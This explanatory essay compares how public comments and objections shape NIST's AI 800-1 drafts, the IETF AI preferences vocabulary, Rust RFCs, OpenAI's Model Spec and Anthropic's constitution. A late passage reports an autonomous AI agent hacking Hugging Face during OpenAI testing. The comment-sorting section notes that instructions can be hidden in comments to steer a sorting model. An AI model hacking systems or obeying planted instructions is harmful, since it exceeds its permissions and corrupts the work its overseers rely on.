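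Not every change strengthened the guidelines. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent" when testing whether attackers could get past a model's safeguards. The second draft listed independence as one of several factors to consider when choosing testers. In its March 2025 letter, CDT asked the institute to clearly recommend that developers include independent experts in their testing teams.

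### What became of the document

The second comment period closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST has published no final version since. The last entry on Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, has that date and the note "processing consultation".

The second draft cited three legal and policy grounds, one of them President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, five days after the draft came out and while the comment period was still open. The revocation probably helps explain why the work stopped, but it didn't oblige NIST to stop, because another of the grounds, the National AI Initiative Act, remained in force.

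The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as FedScoop reported in *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*, and later CAISSI. Under these names it has released drafts on narrower subjects. NIST requested comments by 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which covers how to test language models automatically. Its draft on measuring uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

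An appendix to the second draft of AI 800-1 covered both kinds of test, so people who commented on it can raise the same points about the newer drafts. Those who wanted companies to set risk thresholds or consult independent experts have less opportunity to repeat their requests, which concerned how a company makes decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), sent the day before the deadline, drew on several of the group's earlier reports. AI 800-1 has no final version, so neither this letter nor any other from the second round has influenced one.

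### When a US agency has to answer

NIST broke no general legal duty by leaving these letters unanswered. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency making a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, take comments and explain the final rule. Courts also require the agency to respond to significant comments, a duty the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* in 2015. Roughly, a comment is significant if it is relevant to the decision and, if correct, would require a change to the rule. The agency can answer many people at once and doesn't have to agree with any of them.

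A court can block a rule if the agency fails to answer a concern raised in the comments. In *Ohio v. EPA*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court put on hold a federal air pollution plan covering 23 states. Five justices found that the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to the question of whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out. The four dissenters doubted that anyone had raised this clearly enough in the comments. The justices disagreed partly about how to read a few passages in the comment letters, and agency staff make the same kind of judgement when they split letters into points.

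The Act's comment requirements don't apply to general statements of policy or to an agency's interpretations of existing law. Voluntary guidelines such as AI 800-1 impose no obligations, so an agency that invites comments on them generally doesn't have to reply. Courts also usually review only final decisions with legal consequences, and AI 800-1 never became final. The Federal Register listed NIST's second draft as a "Notice; request for comments", whereas it would normally have listed a binding measure as a proposed rule. However, another law may require an agency to consult on guidance, and a court may treat guidance as a binding rule if the agency enforces it like one.

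Someone whose comment NIST ignored therefore has little prospect of challenging that in court. They can repeat the point in the next round, as the Center for AI Policy did, or publish their comment and look for allies. Both drafts warned that comments were subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act, so a commenter can request the other comments and see who else raised the same objection.

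Voluntary guidelines can matter more later, because legislators may borrow their wording. SIIA pointed out that Colorado had already drawn on NIST guidance in its AI law, and asked the institute to consider what would happen if a regulator made the practices compulsory. A federal agency that did so through a binding rule would have to take comments and answer the significant ones, but a legislature that copied the text into a statute would not.

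NIST could publish dispositions voluntarily, but it would take considerable work. Schuett and colleagues alone made about 30 recommendations. If 70 letters contained ten points each, staff would have to fill in 700 rows, and lobbyists could contest every one. A shorter table that grouped similar points and gave reasons for the main rejections would take much less work, and it would have been enough to explain what happened to the risk thresholds.

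### Sorting comments with language models

A small team can read 70 letters. Some government proposals attract hundreds of thousands, and agencies have started using language models to sort them.

In May 2025 the UK government announced that Consult, a tool built by its own AI team, had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The model generated draft themes, officials revised them, and the model then assigned each response to the matching themes. The government described the results as nearly identical to those of its officials. In the United States, *The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency had built an AI tool to help agencies repeal regulations, and that the tool's planned uses included analysing public comments.

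Agreement with officials on the main themes is a useful measure of whether the tool captures what most people think, but a poor test of whether it will find a decisive objection that only one person made. In the invented table above, 340 commenters complain that 72 hours is too short, and one engineer points out that the clock starts at the wrong moment. A tool that filed all 341 comments under "deadline too short" would be right 99.7% of the time. The agency might then extend the deadline to 96 hours without changing when the clock starts, so a developer who discovered an incident on day five would still be late.

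A capable model could probably spot the engineer's point if asked, so the risk of missing it comes largely from the instruction. An official who asks for the main themes is asking the model to leave out rare points, and a better model will follow that instruction more faithfully. Asking what each comment would change in the text, if it were correct, is closer to the test that courts use for significance. The engineer's comment would then stand out because it calls for a different edit from the other 340.

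Before relying on a sorting tool, agencies can test whether it misses rare, serious objections by planting a few among real letters and counting how many reach the final list. Staff could read every point the model places in a small group or can't place at all, along with a random sample from the large groups. Each entry on the list should link to the sentence it came from, so that commenters can check whether the tool summarized their letters correctly. Agencies should also expect manipulation. A campaign can use a language model to write thousands of differently worded versions of one letter, which software that detects only exact copies will miss. A sender can also hide instructions to the sorting model inside a comment.

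If an agency's software loses a significant comment on a binding rule, the agency is still responsible for that comment, and a court can send the rule back. With voluntary guidelines, the commenter may be the only person able to notice the loss.

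## Deciding by rough consensus

NIST could publish a second draft without answering comments on the first. The rough consensus rule of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), by contrast, requires a working group to address objections before its text can advance. Since September 2025, objections have held up a proposed standard for telling AI companies how they may use web pages.

### The rule and its steps

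The IETF has no membership list and anyone can join a working group's mailing list, so a vote would reward whoever recruited the most people. Instead, the chairs judge whether the group has rough consensus. Scott Bradner set out this rule in 1998 in RFC 2418, which covers working groups, two years after he set out the standards process in RFC 2026. Support from 51% of participants isn't enough, 99% is more than enough, and the chairs should not be swayed by volume or persistence.

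Pete Resnick explained the reasoning behind rough consensus in RFC 7282, an advisory document from 2014. A group has to address every issue by considering it and then either changing the text or deciding, for a reason, not to. In one of his examples, over a hundred people want to go ahead with a protocol, but a few warn that it will congest the network because it cannot slow down, and nobody replies to them. The group has no consensus, even if a hundred people then write in to say that the text is ready. By the same logic, five engineers who agree do not have consensus if they ignored a sixth engineer's objection.

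The rule can also work against objectors. Resnick describes a small group in which one expert prefers an elegant new algorithm, and the others explain why they would rather keep a well-tested one. If a hundred newcomers then back the expert without adding an argument, the chair can still declare rough consensus for the text, even if only five people support it.

At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for one option and then for the other. It's hard to count hums or tell who is humming, so people can disagree with their employer without much risk. Many participants now attend remotely, and chairs often run an online poll instead. Resnick wanted chairs to use a hum to find out what still needs discussion rather than to settle the question. Under RFC 2418, chairs must take new decisions made at a meeting back to the mailing list.

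When the chairs think a text is ready, they usually announce a working group last call, typically two weeks long. If the text passes, it goes to the area director, who supervises the group and appoints its chairs. A second last call, open to the whole IETF, lasts at least two weeks. The Internet Engineering Steering Group, which consists mainly of the area directors, then reviews the text. Any area director can hold it up by recording a "Discuss" position with reasons.

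Someone who thinks a working group has decided wrongly complains first to its chairs, then to the area director, then to the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate oversight committee. RFC 2026 gives two grounds for complaint: the group didn't adequately consider the person's views, or it made a technical choice that seriously endangers the group's work. An appeal must start within two months of the decision. The Architecture Board can annul the steering group's decision but can't substitute its own. The trustees of the Internet Society hear only claims that the procedures themselves are inadequate.

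Rough consensus still depends heavily on the chairs' judgment, because there is no numerical threshold for when a group has "addressed" an objection. Two careful chairs could read the same mailing list and disagree about whether the group has done so.

### From charter to last call

Many websites use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which addresses they may fetch. The robots.txt standard gives publishers no way to allow a page in search results but keep it out of AI training. On 7 January 2025, the IETF set up the AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) to fill this gap, with Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan as chairs.

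The charter in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* calls for a vocabulary of preferences, ways to attach them to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting ones. It excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training. The IETF's record of the group lists an original deadline of 31 August 2025, which gave the group less than eight months.

In April, participants at a meeting in Brussels agreed on a simple structure, with one category for automated analysis of any kind and narrower ones for training. They found it much harder to agree on "use", meaning what a finished AI system does with a page, such as reading an article to answer someone's question. Publishers wanted control over use because they expected future business to depend on it. Others feared that a site could then object to almost any software containing AI, including tools for disabled people.

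The objectors also worried that a voluntary preference might become a legal duty. They pointed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise to respect robots.txt. Open Future, where the vocabulary's co-editor Paul Keller works, argued in its update *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) that this concern was overstated because the promise covers only training.

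In Madrid in July, the chairs wanted a text "good enough to be shipped quickly", according to the minutes in the IETF's *AI Preferences*. On 8 August they told the editors to remove "use" because they saw no path to consensus on it. The chairs believed the group already agreed on training and on the broad category. A publisher who thought the removal was wrong had two months to begin an appeal.

### The September last call

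Nottingham opened a two-week last call on 4 September 2025 and asked objectors to give reasons. On 9 September, Eric Rescorla, who edited TLS 1.3, a widely used web encryption standard, objected to the whole approach. He thought the categories depended too much on how AI systems currently work.

He imagined a company that collects the usual enormous amount of text but trains its model on only a small part of it. The company stores the rest privately, and the model looks up relevant articles whenever it writes an answer. For a publisher, the result is the same as with an ordinary model, because the system uses the publisher's work to generate new content. Under the draft, however, the stored articles would not count as training data, so whether a company had respected a refusal would depend on an engineering choice that the publisher had no reason to care about.

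Rescorla suggested sorting uses by their effect on the website. Search directs readers to a page, while a substitute gives them something to read instead. He admitted these categories would be harder to define precisely, but saw little value in precise definitions that didn't fit the problem.

He also criticised individual terms. A crawler has to process a page automatically to find its links, so refusing "automated processing" meant refusing crawlers, which publishers can already do with robots.txt. The draft's definition of AI could cover any statistical technique. He expected many publishers who objected only to generative AI to refuse "AI training" and accidentally rule out useful applications.

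Less than four hours later, Nottingham (2025) replied on the mailing list, splitting the message into eight numbered issues and asking Rescorla to point out anything he had missed. Agency staff also split comment letters into issues, but Nottingham did it in public, where Rescorla could correct him. The group was still working through most of these issues six months later.

Other participants also raised fundamental objections, and the last call failed. The group's public update, *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (IETF, 2025), highlighted the observation that AI is a technique, not a purpose. Forbidding the use of AI on a page is a little like forbidding the use of the Python programming language on it. A publisher is more likely to care what the processing is for.

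The chairs had not expected this response. Their slides for the next meeting, *AI Preferences* (IETF, 2025), noted that many people had joined since Brussels and that the strength of the disagreement had not been apparent before. The people in the room in Brussels had agreed, and the last call tested whether everyone else did too.

On 23 September, five days after the last call closed, the area director moved both deadlines to August 2026. The group met to redesign the vocabulary a week later, so the redesign did not cause the postponement.

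### A new design, then a smaller one

In Zürich at the start of October, participants worked out three new categories. *Foundation model production* covered training or fine-tuning a large general-purpose model. *AI output* covered using a page to generate something an AI system presents to its users. *Search* was a special case of AI output limited to results that link to the source and quote it word for word.

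Participants criticised all three in Montreal the following month. Several found it confusing to place search inside AI output, because publishers generally want to allow search and refuse much of the rest. Martin Thomson of Mozilla, the vocabulary's other editor, immediately agreed to separate them. He also pointed out that an excerpt could be the entire article. According to the IETF minutes, a man who runs a small travel blog liked the search definition because he could explain it to other bloggers. But participants could not agree on who would be responsible if one company's system passed a page to another's, or how to test whether a company had followed a preference.

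The 1 December version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) kept only foundation model production and search. By March 2026 the chairs were calling their goal a "Minimum Viable Product", the smallest version worth having (IETF minutes, 2026). Some participants objected to what this left out. At an interim meeting that month, one called control over AI summaries the central issue for the future of the web (IETF, *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting*, 2026).

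In April the group met for three days in Toronto and took several polls. Participants strongly preferred a broad definition of training that covered AI models in general. They also voted 75% to 25% to stop requiring word-for-word excerpts in search results, partly to allow for translation and text-to-speech. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) list both results as preliminary and subject to confirmation on the mailing list.

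The 19 August version of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) narrowed the broad definition of AI model training to using content to change the learned parameters of a model "used to generate synthetic content". This excludes training a model that only sorts email or ranks results. Some people in Toronto had feared that a company could train a model for one stated purpose and later use it to generate text. The August wording addresses this because the definition depends on what the model is used for, not what its developer designed it for.

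Keller and Thomson also revised the definition of search, which now means an application whose main purpose is to select items and direct users to them with a link and without summaries. A search engine may train models on a page if it uses those models only for search.

### The missed deadline of August 2026

The chairs had planned to present the group's proposals to the wider IETF in Vienna in July 2026, but that meeting did not produce an agreed text. The editors warned at the top of the August version that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS", in whole or in part.

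The group met again in late August and revised both definitions, but the editors kept the warning in their next version, dated 14 September. The August deadline passed, and Search Engine Journal's *Google's Illyes* reported that in October the companion draft on robots.txt still had not gone to the steering group. Alissa Cooper's *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) reported that, as of 4 November, the group had nearly settled the definition of training and provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search, but was still arguing about use.

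The IETF next met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. Even full agreement there would not have completed the standard. Participants on the mailing list would still have had to confirm the agreement, and the standard would then have needed an IETF-wide last call and the steering group's review.

### What publishers and crawler operators used meanwhile

Publishers kept adding crawlers to robots.txt one at a time, and some companies offered their own controls. Since 2023, sites have been able to name "Google-Extended" in robots.txt to keep their pages out of the training of future Gemini models. Microsoft gave sites two page-level tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to limit how its AI products used their content.

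Other organisations offered alternatives. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, blocks AI crawlers by default for its customers, and Really Simple Licensing gives publishers a way to charge crawlers, according to The Indian Express' *How a new standard could make it easier for publishers*. *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025) proposed another set of preferences for search and training. IAB Tech Lab, an advertising industry body, published guidance on managing crawlers after finding that many publishers had no formal strategy, according to TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Releases Guidance for Managing AI Crawlers and Bots*.

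On 30 October 2026, four of the largest AI companies acted without waiting for the working group. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a proposal, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would support it. Under Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a site states its preference by writing a robots.txt rule as if for a crawler named "__usage_ai-training". Crawlers can already read rules in this form, so sites don't have to wait for a new file format. Existing rules, even one that bars every crawler, don't count as refusing training, so a site that adds no new rule has expressed no preference.

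Kelley's proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing in the IETF. Anyone can submit one, and people submit more than a thousand each year, according to Cooper. But Anthropic has started to implement Kelley's draft, Microsoft will begin on 1 February 2027, Google aims to begin early in 2027, and OpenAI has promised support within months. Cooper thought that support from these four companies might make it a de facto standard.

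In Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, called the companies' approach the "antithesis" of how the IETF works. He also objected that the approach treats silence as permission. Google answered, in a response quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, that publishers could benefit from the group's definition of training while discussion of the other terms continued.

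The companies will respond differently to the same signal. Google plans to treat a refusal as a block on Google-Extended, which also stops Gemini Apps from looking up the site's pages to answer questions. Microsoft has a separate setting for such lookups, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*. OpenAI's description of the training it will stop sounds narrower than the draft's, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*. Google and Microsoft differ on "use", which the working group had removed because it could not agree.

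Digiday also cited data suggesting that crawlers rarely check robots.txt. Over 30 days, the four companies' crawlers made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties, and only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt, which is about 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 per property per day. The low percentage doesn't show that crawlers ignored the file, because a crawler can read it once and then fetch thousands of pages. A better test would compare the pages they fetched with the rules in force at the time.

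### Did consensus block a standard or catch a mistake?

Publishers could reasonably say that rough consensus let latecomers block a standard they needed. The objectors could reply that the process allowed them to catch a faulty vocabulary before anyone relied on it. One way to judge between these views is to apply the September 2025 and August 2026 texts to the same ordinary uses of a web page.

| Use of the page | Category in September 2025 | Category in August 2026 |
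|---|---|---|
| Training a chatbot | Generative AI training | AI model training |
| Training a spam filter | AI training | None |
| Training a model that only ranks search results | Unclear: AI training or search | Search |
| Following links to find other pages | Automated processing, on Rescorla's reading | Search, if a search engine does it; otherwise none |
| Reading an article to write an answer for a user | Automated processing | None |

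Under the earlier text, a museum that refused AI training to keep its pictures out of image generators would also have refused to help train spam filters, and might have made its pages harder to find through search. These faults would have been hard to correct after publication. Sites would already have stated preferences using the old meanings, and a programmer can't tell from one line in a file which meaning its author intended.

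The case that the process blocked a useful standard rests mainly on the category for training generative models. The drafts of summer 2025 already had this as a separate category, and the definition of August 2026 is much the same. In Zürich the chairs thought consensus on training was possible and asked whether the group could deliver only that preference. If the group had done so, publishers might have had an agreed signal in the first half of 2026.

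But separating training from search was difficult. Thomson told the Montreal meeting that companies use foundation models to build search engines, so refusing to allow training might still affect a site's search results. The group needed an exception for search, and it was still arguing over the wording in April. The four companies avoided the problem by relying on their own policies. Google, for example, promises that blocking Google-Extended won't affect a site's place in Google Search.

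An earlier standard would have helped publishers only if crawler operators had followed it. The publishers' case would be much stronger with evidence that large AI companies were ready to honour the September 2025 text. It would be weaker if those companies would have ignored the text, or if sites using a similarly broad refusal had disappeared from search results.

The evidence so far supports the decision to stop the text in September 2025. The following year is harder to defend, because the group held up a nearly agreed training preference while it argued about other terms. Publishers could have used the broad category in the September text to refuse almost everything, including AI-written answers based on their articles, but the redesigned vocabulary of August 2026 doesn't let them express that refusal.

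A general weakness of rough consensus is that nothing changes when a group can't agree, which suits whoever is content with existing practice. While the group talked, AI companies could go on collecting pages and publishers had to keep updating their lists of crawlers. Taking part was also harder for some than for others. EDRLab, a European digital publishing organisation, wrote that most participants were Americans with a web background and that people had to follow email, GitHub and meeting chat at the same time.

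### Rust's final comment period

The programming language Rust, whose RFC process was one of the models for the Model Context Protocol's own process, has a fixed team for each subject. When a team member thinks a proposal has had enough discussion, they propose a final comment period and an outcome: merge, close or postpone. A bot then posts a list of the team's members, with a box for each to tick.

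The final comment period starts once more than half the members have signed off, no more than two sign-offs are missing, and no concerns are open. A team of eight therefore needs six sign-offs, and a team of five needs three. Rust's written process asks every member to sign off, but the bot allows two sign-offs to be missing, which keeps absent members from holding up a proposal. The period lasts ten calendar days. If someone raises a substantial new argument in that time, the team can cancel it and reopen the discussion.

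A team member can block a proposal by registering a named concern with the bot. A single open concern prevents the period from starting, even if everyone else has signed off. The concern normally stays open until the member who raised it marks it as resolved, and the rule sets no deadline for this.

A Rust team member can block a proposal more firmly than an IETF participant can, because no chair can rule that the group has already addressed the concern. Outsiders have less power than they would in the IETF. They can argue in the public discussion, but they need a team member to register a concern for them. Most of the team has also signed off on the outcome by the time the final comment period opens, so an outsider who arrives then has to persuade members to reconsider.

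## How AI companies change their own documents on model behaviour

OpenAI decides on changes to its Model Spec, and Anthropic decides on changes to its constitution for Claude. Both companies ask for advice, some of it from the public, but outside objectors cannot delay a change. Both also use these documents to guide training, so a new sentence can change how a model treats everyone who uses it.

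### How OpenAI revises the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec covers matters such as which requests a model should refuse, whose instructions take priority, and how careful an AI agent should be before it spends money or deletes files. *Introducing the Model Spec* called the May 2024 version a first draft that OpenAI expected to change. By February 2025, OpenAI was keeping successive versions in a public GitHub repository. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* invited feedback but warned that OpenAI wouldn't write a blog post about every update, so anyone who wants to follow the changes has to check the changelog.

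Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec or comment on someone else's proposal, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and many more from research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and other departments have commented on it. A broad group from across the company approves the final version. OpenAI was pleasantly surprised that staff could often reach consensus, especially once they had written down a trade-off precisely enough to see where they disagreed.

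Most updates begin when the public or staff notice a confusing passage or a fault in a model's behaviour, when a safety policy changes, or when a new product raises questions that the text doesn't cover. Outsiders can fill in feedback forms, publish criticism or take part in studies. OpenAI credited public feedback with many changes since 2024, but did not say which comments led to which changes.

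OpenAI's account leaves out who the approvers are, how many must agree, and who decides if they disagree. Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave a partial answer in a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, saying that he or the board could overrule such decisions. Outsiders also can't see which proposals failed inside the company, or why.

OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour it expects to achieve within about three months. When a model behaves differently from the text, the company may retrain the model or rewrite the text. Either can be reasonable, but rewriting may lower the rule to match what the model already does. Outsiders can see from the published versions that a rule has changed, but they need OpenAI's reason to know whether it was lowered to fit the model.

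### The collective alignment study of August 2025

OpenAI has also tried to find out systematically what the public wants. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States and others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

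Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI had chosen prompts for which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Each prompt came with four possible responses. The researchers generated three to represent different realistic opinions and produced the fourth with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants ranked the four responses and explained their ranking. They also scored a set of ready-made criteria for judging the responses and wrote some of their own.

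The researchers compared these rankings with the Spec by giving the document to a reasoning model and telling it to rank the same four responses as the text required. When GPT-5 Thinking did the ranking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

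The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts how often a person and the model put two responses in the same order, random rankings would score 50%. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on human preference data, and acknowledged that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the document. Having the same model rank the responses without seeing the Spec would help test this. If agreement stayed near 80%, the study would provide little evidence about whether the public agreed with the text.

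### From rankings to new wording

The researchers tried two ways of turning the largest disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, a researcher read the participants' answers and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether their explanations supported the changes. In the second, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranking model into closer agreement with the participants.

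In the human-led method, the researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher saw that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher can read only so many answers, and OpenAI wanted a method that would still work with far more people. The automated method's weakness was that it counted a change as an improvement only if it worked on the ranking model, and a different model might have responded differently to the same wording.

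OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, changes already under way, and risks that the study couldn't measure, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. It adopted some proposals, deferred others to later work, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. OpenAI was less willing to change higher-authority rules in response to the public, so participants had the least influence over the rules that no user can override.

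The adopted changes appeared in the revision of 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the study with several improvements to the Spec's sections on safety limits and on honesty and objectivity, but don't list them. The company did not adopt changes in two main areas, political content tailored to particular groups and erotica for adults. It thought people's answers to single prompts left out important considerations in both. Someone might want help with one campaign message without considering what would happen if political groups sent millions of tailored ones. Participants who judged a piece of erotica weren't weighing children's safety or the risk that users would become emotionally reliant on the model.

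OpenAI also noted that the sample was small compared with the world's population, that the language requirement skewed it, and that the company's choice of prompts influenced the answers. It added that averages hid disagreements among participants that no single default could resolve.

The most serious limit is that the researchers never showed participants the final proposals. Someone who prefers a blunter answer to one question about a conspiracy theory may not want a rule that makes every answer on disputed subjects blunter. OpenAI acknowledged that its proposals might not match what participants had meant, and that it would need to go back and ask them to find out. It also conceded that the result might lack sufficient legitimacy because many parts of the process were automated and hard for people to interpret.

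### Why this was a survey and not an RFC process

In an RFC process, people see the proposed wording and can object to it before anyone decides. In the OpenAI study, participants supplied evidence and the researchers used it to write the wording. Participants had no chance to point out that a new sentence was ambiguous, that the researchers had misread an answer, or that the reviewers had a poor reason for rejecting a change. They also couldn't easily raise subjects that OpenAI's prompts didn't cover.

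A survey has advantages. Few people will read a document as long as the Model Spec and write a letter about it, but OpenAI could recruit people in Chile or Kenya who would probably never have sent one. No organisation could increase its influence by submitting hundreds of copies of a letter. OpenAI also released the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, so other researchers can analyse the answers. It explained in general terms why it had held back on some changes, whereas NIST published no comparable list of rejected requests for AI 800-1.

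The two methods are good at finding different problems. OpenAI could learn from a survey that most people dislike being lectured, but it would be unlikely to learn that two of its rules contradict each other, which one careful reader of the draft could point out. OpenAI could have gained some of the benefits of both methods by sending the main proposals back to the people it had surveyed, with sample responses under the old and new wording. That would have tested whether the researchers had understood the participants' views, and would have cost much less than recruiting the original 1,000 people.

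### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI announced the update in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, effective that day. It does not appear to have opened a draft for public comment first. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI invited opinions on the values and trade-offs when it published the finished version, so objections could influence only a later version.

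In September 2025, after releasing an agent that could take actions for users, OpenAI added a principle on controlling side effects to its *Model Spec*. Side effects are other things an agent may do while carrying out a task, such as spending money, sending emails, deleting files or passing private data to a website. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) required agents to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to favour actions they could easily undo. For example, an agent asked to clean up an inbox should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them, and show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

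Every rule in the Spec has one of five authority levels, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users and developers can't override a root-level rule, but a user-level rule is a default that they can switch off with an explicit instruction. In the October 2026 revision, OpenAI moved the principle on side effects from root level down to user level.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, published five days later, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) regretted the change. He quoted the changelog entry, "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle", which gives no reason for the change. He also reported an assessment from Anthropic's Claude Opus that the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

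That judgment is mostly right when only the user's own property is at stake. Under the 2025 text, a user could already agree with the agent on which side effects were acceptable. The difference is clearer when a developer gives a blanket instruction, such as telling the model in an inbox-cleaning app to work fast and ignore side effects. Under the 2025 text, the model still had to favour archiving over deleting. On a plain reading of the new authority levels, it could follow the developer's instruction, which the inbox's owner might never see.

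The older rule also required agents to consider people other than the user. A user can accept the risk of losing their own files but can't accept it for a colleague whose document the agent overwrites. When the principle was at root level, it applied to the colleague's document whatever the user said. The colleague's protection now depends more on the Spec's other rules about harm.

Other limits on agents remain. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, an agent booking a trip must stay within the agreed budget and deadline, even if exceeding them would benefit the user. If a user tells it to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, it may not invent a death in the family. OpenAI also kept a root-level instruction that models should treat side effects as real even if the situation seems to be a test. It added a section on supporting human oversight,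 which Mowshowitz welcomed.

OpenAI could have had good reasons for the change. Users often know best how much caution a task needs. An agent that asks permission for every trivial step may get people into the habit of approving everything without reading, a danger OpenAI noted in the 2025 text. As Infobae noted, the revision came with clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs between goals. That guidance may do more to prevent accidents than the authority level does.

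But the change came when people had particular reason to ask about it. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the revision followed growing scrutiny of AI alignment after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had hacked Hugging Face during testing. Readers who knew of the hack might well have wondered why OpenAI was making a rule on side effects easier to override. With a comment period, the company would have heard that question before it decided, and could still have gone ahead.

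OpenAI disclosed the change in its changelog, which made it easy for a critic to find within days. NIST, by contrast, left the removal of risk thresholds out of its list of main updates to AI 800-1. But Mowshowitz thought one label in OpenAI's changelog was misleading, which would make the changelog less useful. OpenAI had removed or reduced passages that encouraged the model to love humanity and be curious, and had described this as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz considered those passages part of the model's values and would have given them more authority.

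### Who wrote Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 22 January 2026. The previous one was mostly a list of principles, some of them based on documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the new one, Anthropic explains why it wants Claude to behave in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous cases. Under this constitution, if Claude's aims conflict, it should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight.

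Anthropic named the main authors. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads its work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith, also a philosopher, wrote significant parts, and Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky contributed. Readers therefore know whose reasoning they are reading, although someone else may have approved it.

Anthropic also asked outside experts for feedback while it was writing, and expected to consult specialists in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions. These reviewers could object to a draft before Anthropic had settled the text, which the participants in OpenAI's study could not do. But Anthropic chose whom to ask. Without a public record of each objection and the reply to it, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers found serious faults or how many of them Anthropic corrected.

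Several Claude models also gave feedback on drafts. Such feedback can be useful because a model can quickly read the whole document, try it on thousands of imagined requests and report where two passages conflict. A model's approval is much less useful as evidence that the text is good, because Anthropic trained those models, partly on its earlier principles, and they may well agree with the company for that reason. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to develop more formal ways of getting Claude's views on its approach.

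Anthropic has made no similar arrangement for the public. It said it expected to revise the constitution, but published no amendment procedure with it. Readers don't know who must approve a change, how much notice they will get, or whether anyone outside the company will see the wording first.

Anthropic had tried a more open method in 2023. Working with a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project, it asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants could propose statements and vote on one another's, and researchers used the results to train an experimental model. Anthropic later added one of these principles, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. An outsider can trace that principle back to public input, though Anthropic still chose which one to use.

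### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

In February 2026, a month after publishing the constitution, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. In the first version, from September 2023, the company had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with their capabilities. The new version no longer includes unilateral commitments to pause.

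Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of its safety goals.

This policy, unlike the constitution, already had a written amendment procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic also had to publish any new version before it took effect and record what had changed. But the procedure included no public comment period. *TIME* reported that Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for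 dangerous capabilities, had reviewed an early draft, so at least one outsider was invited to see the text in advance.

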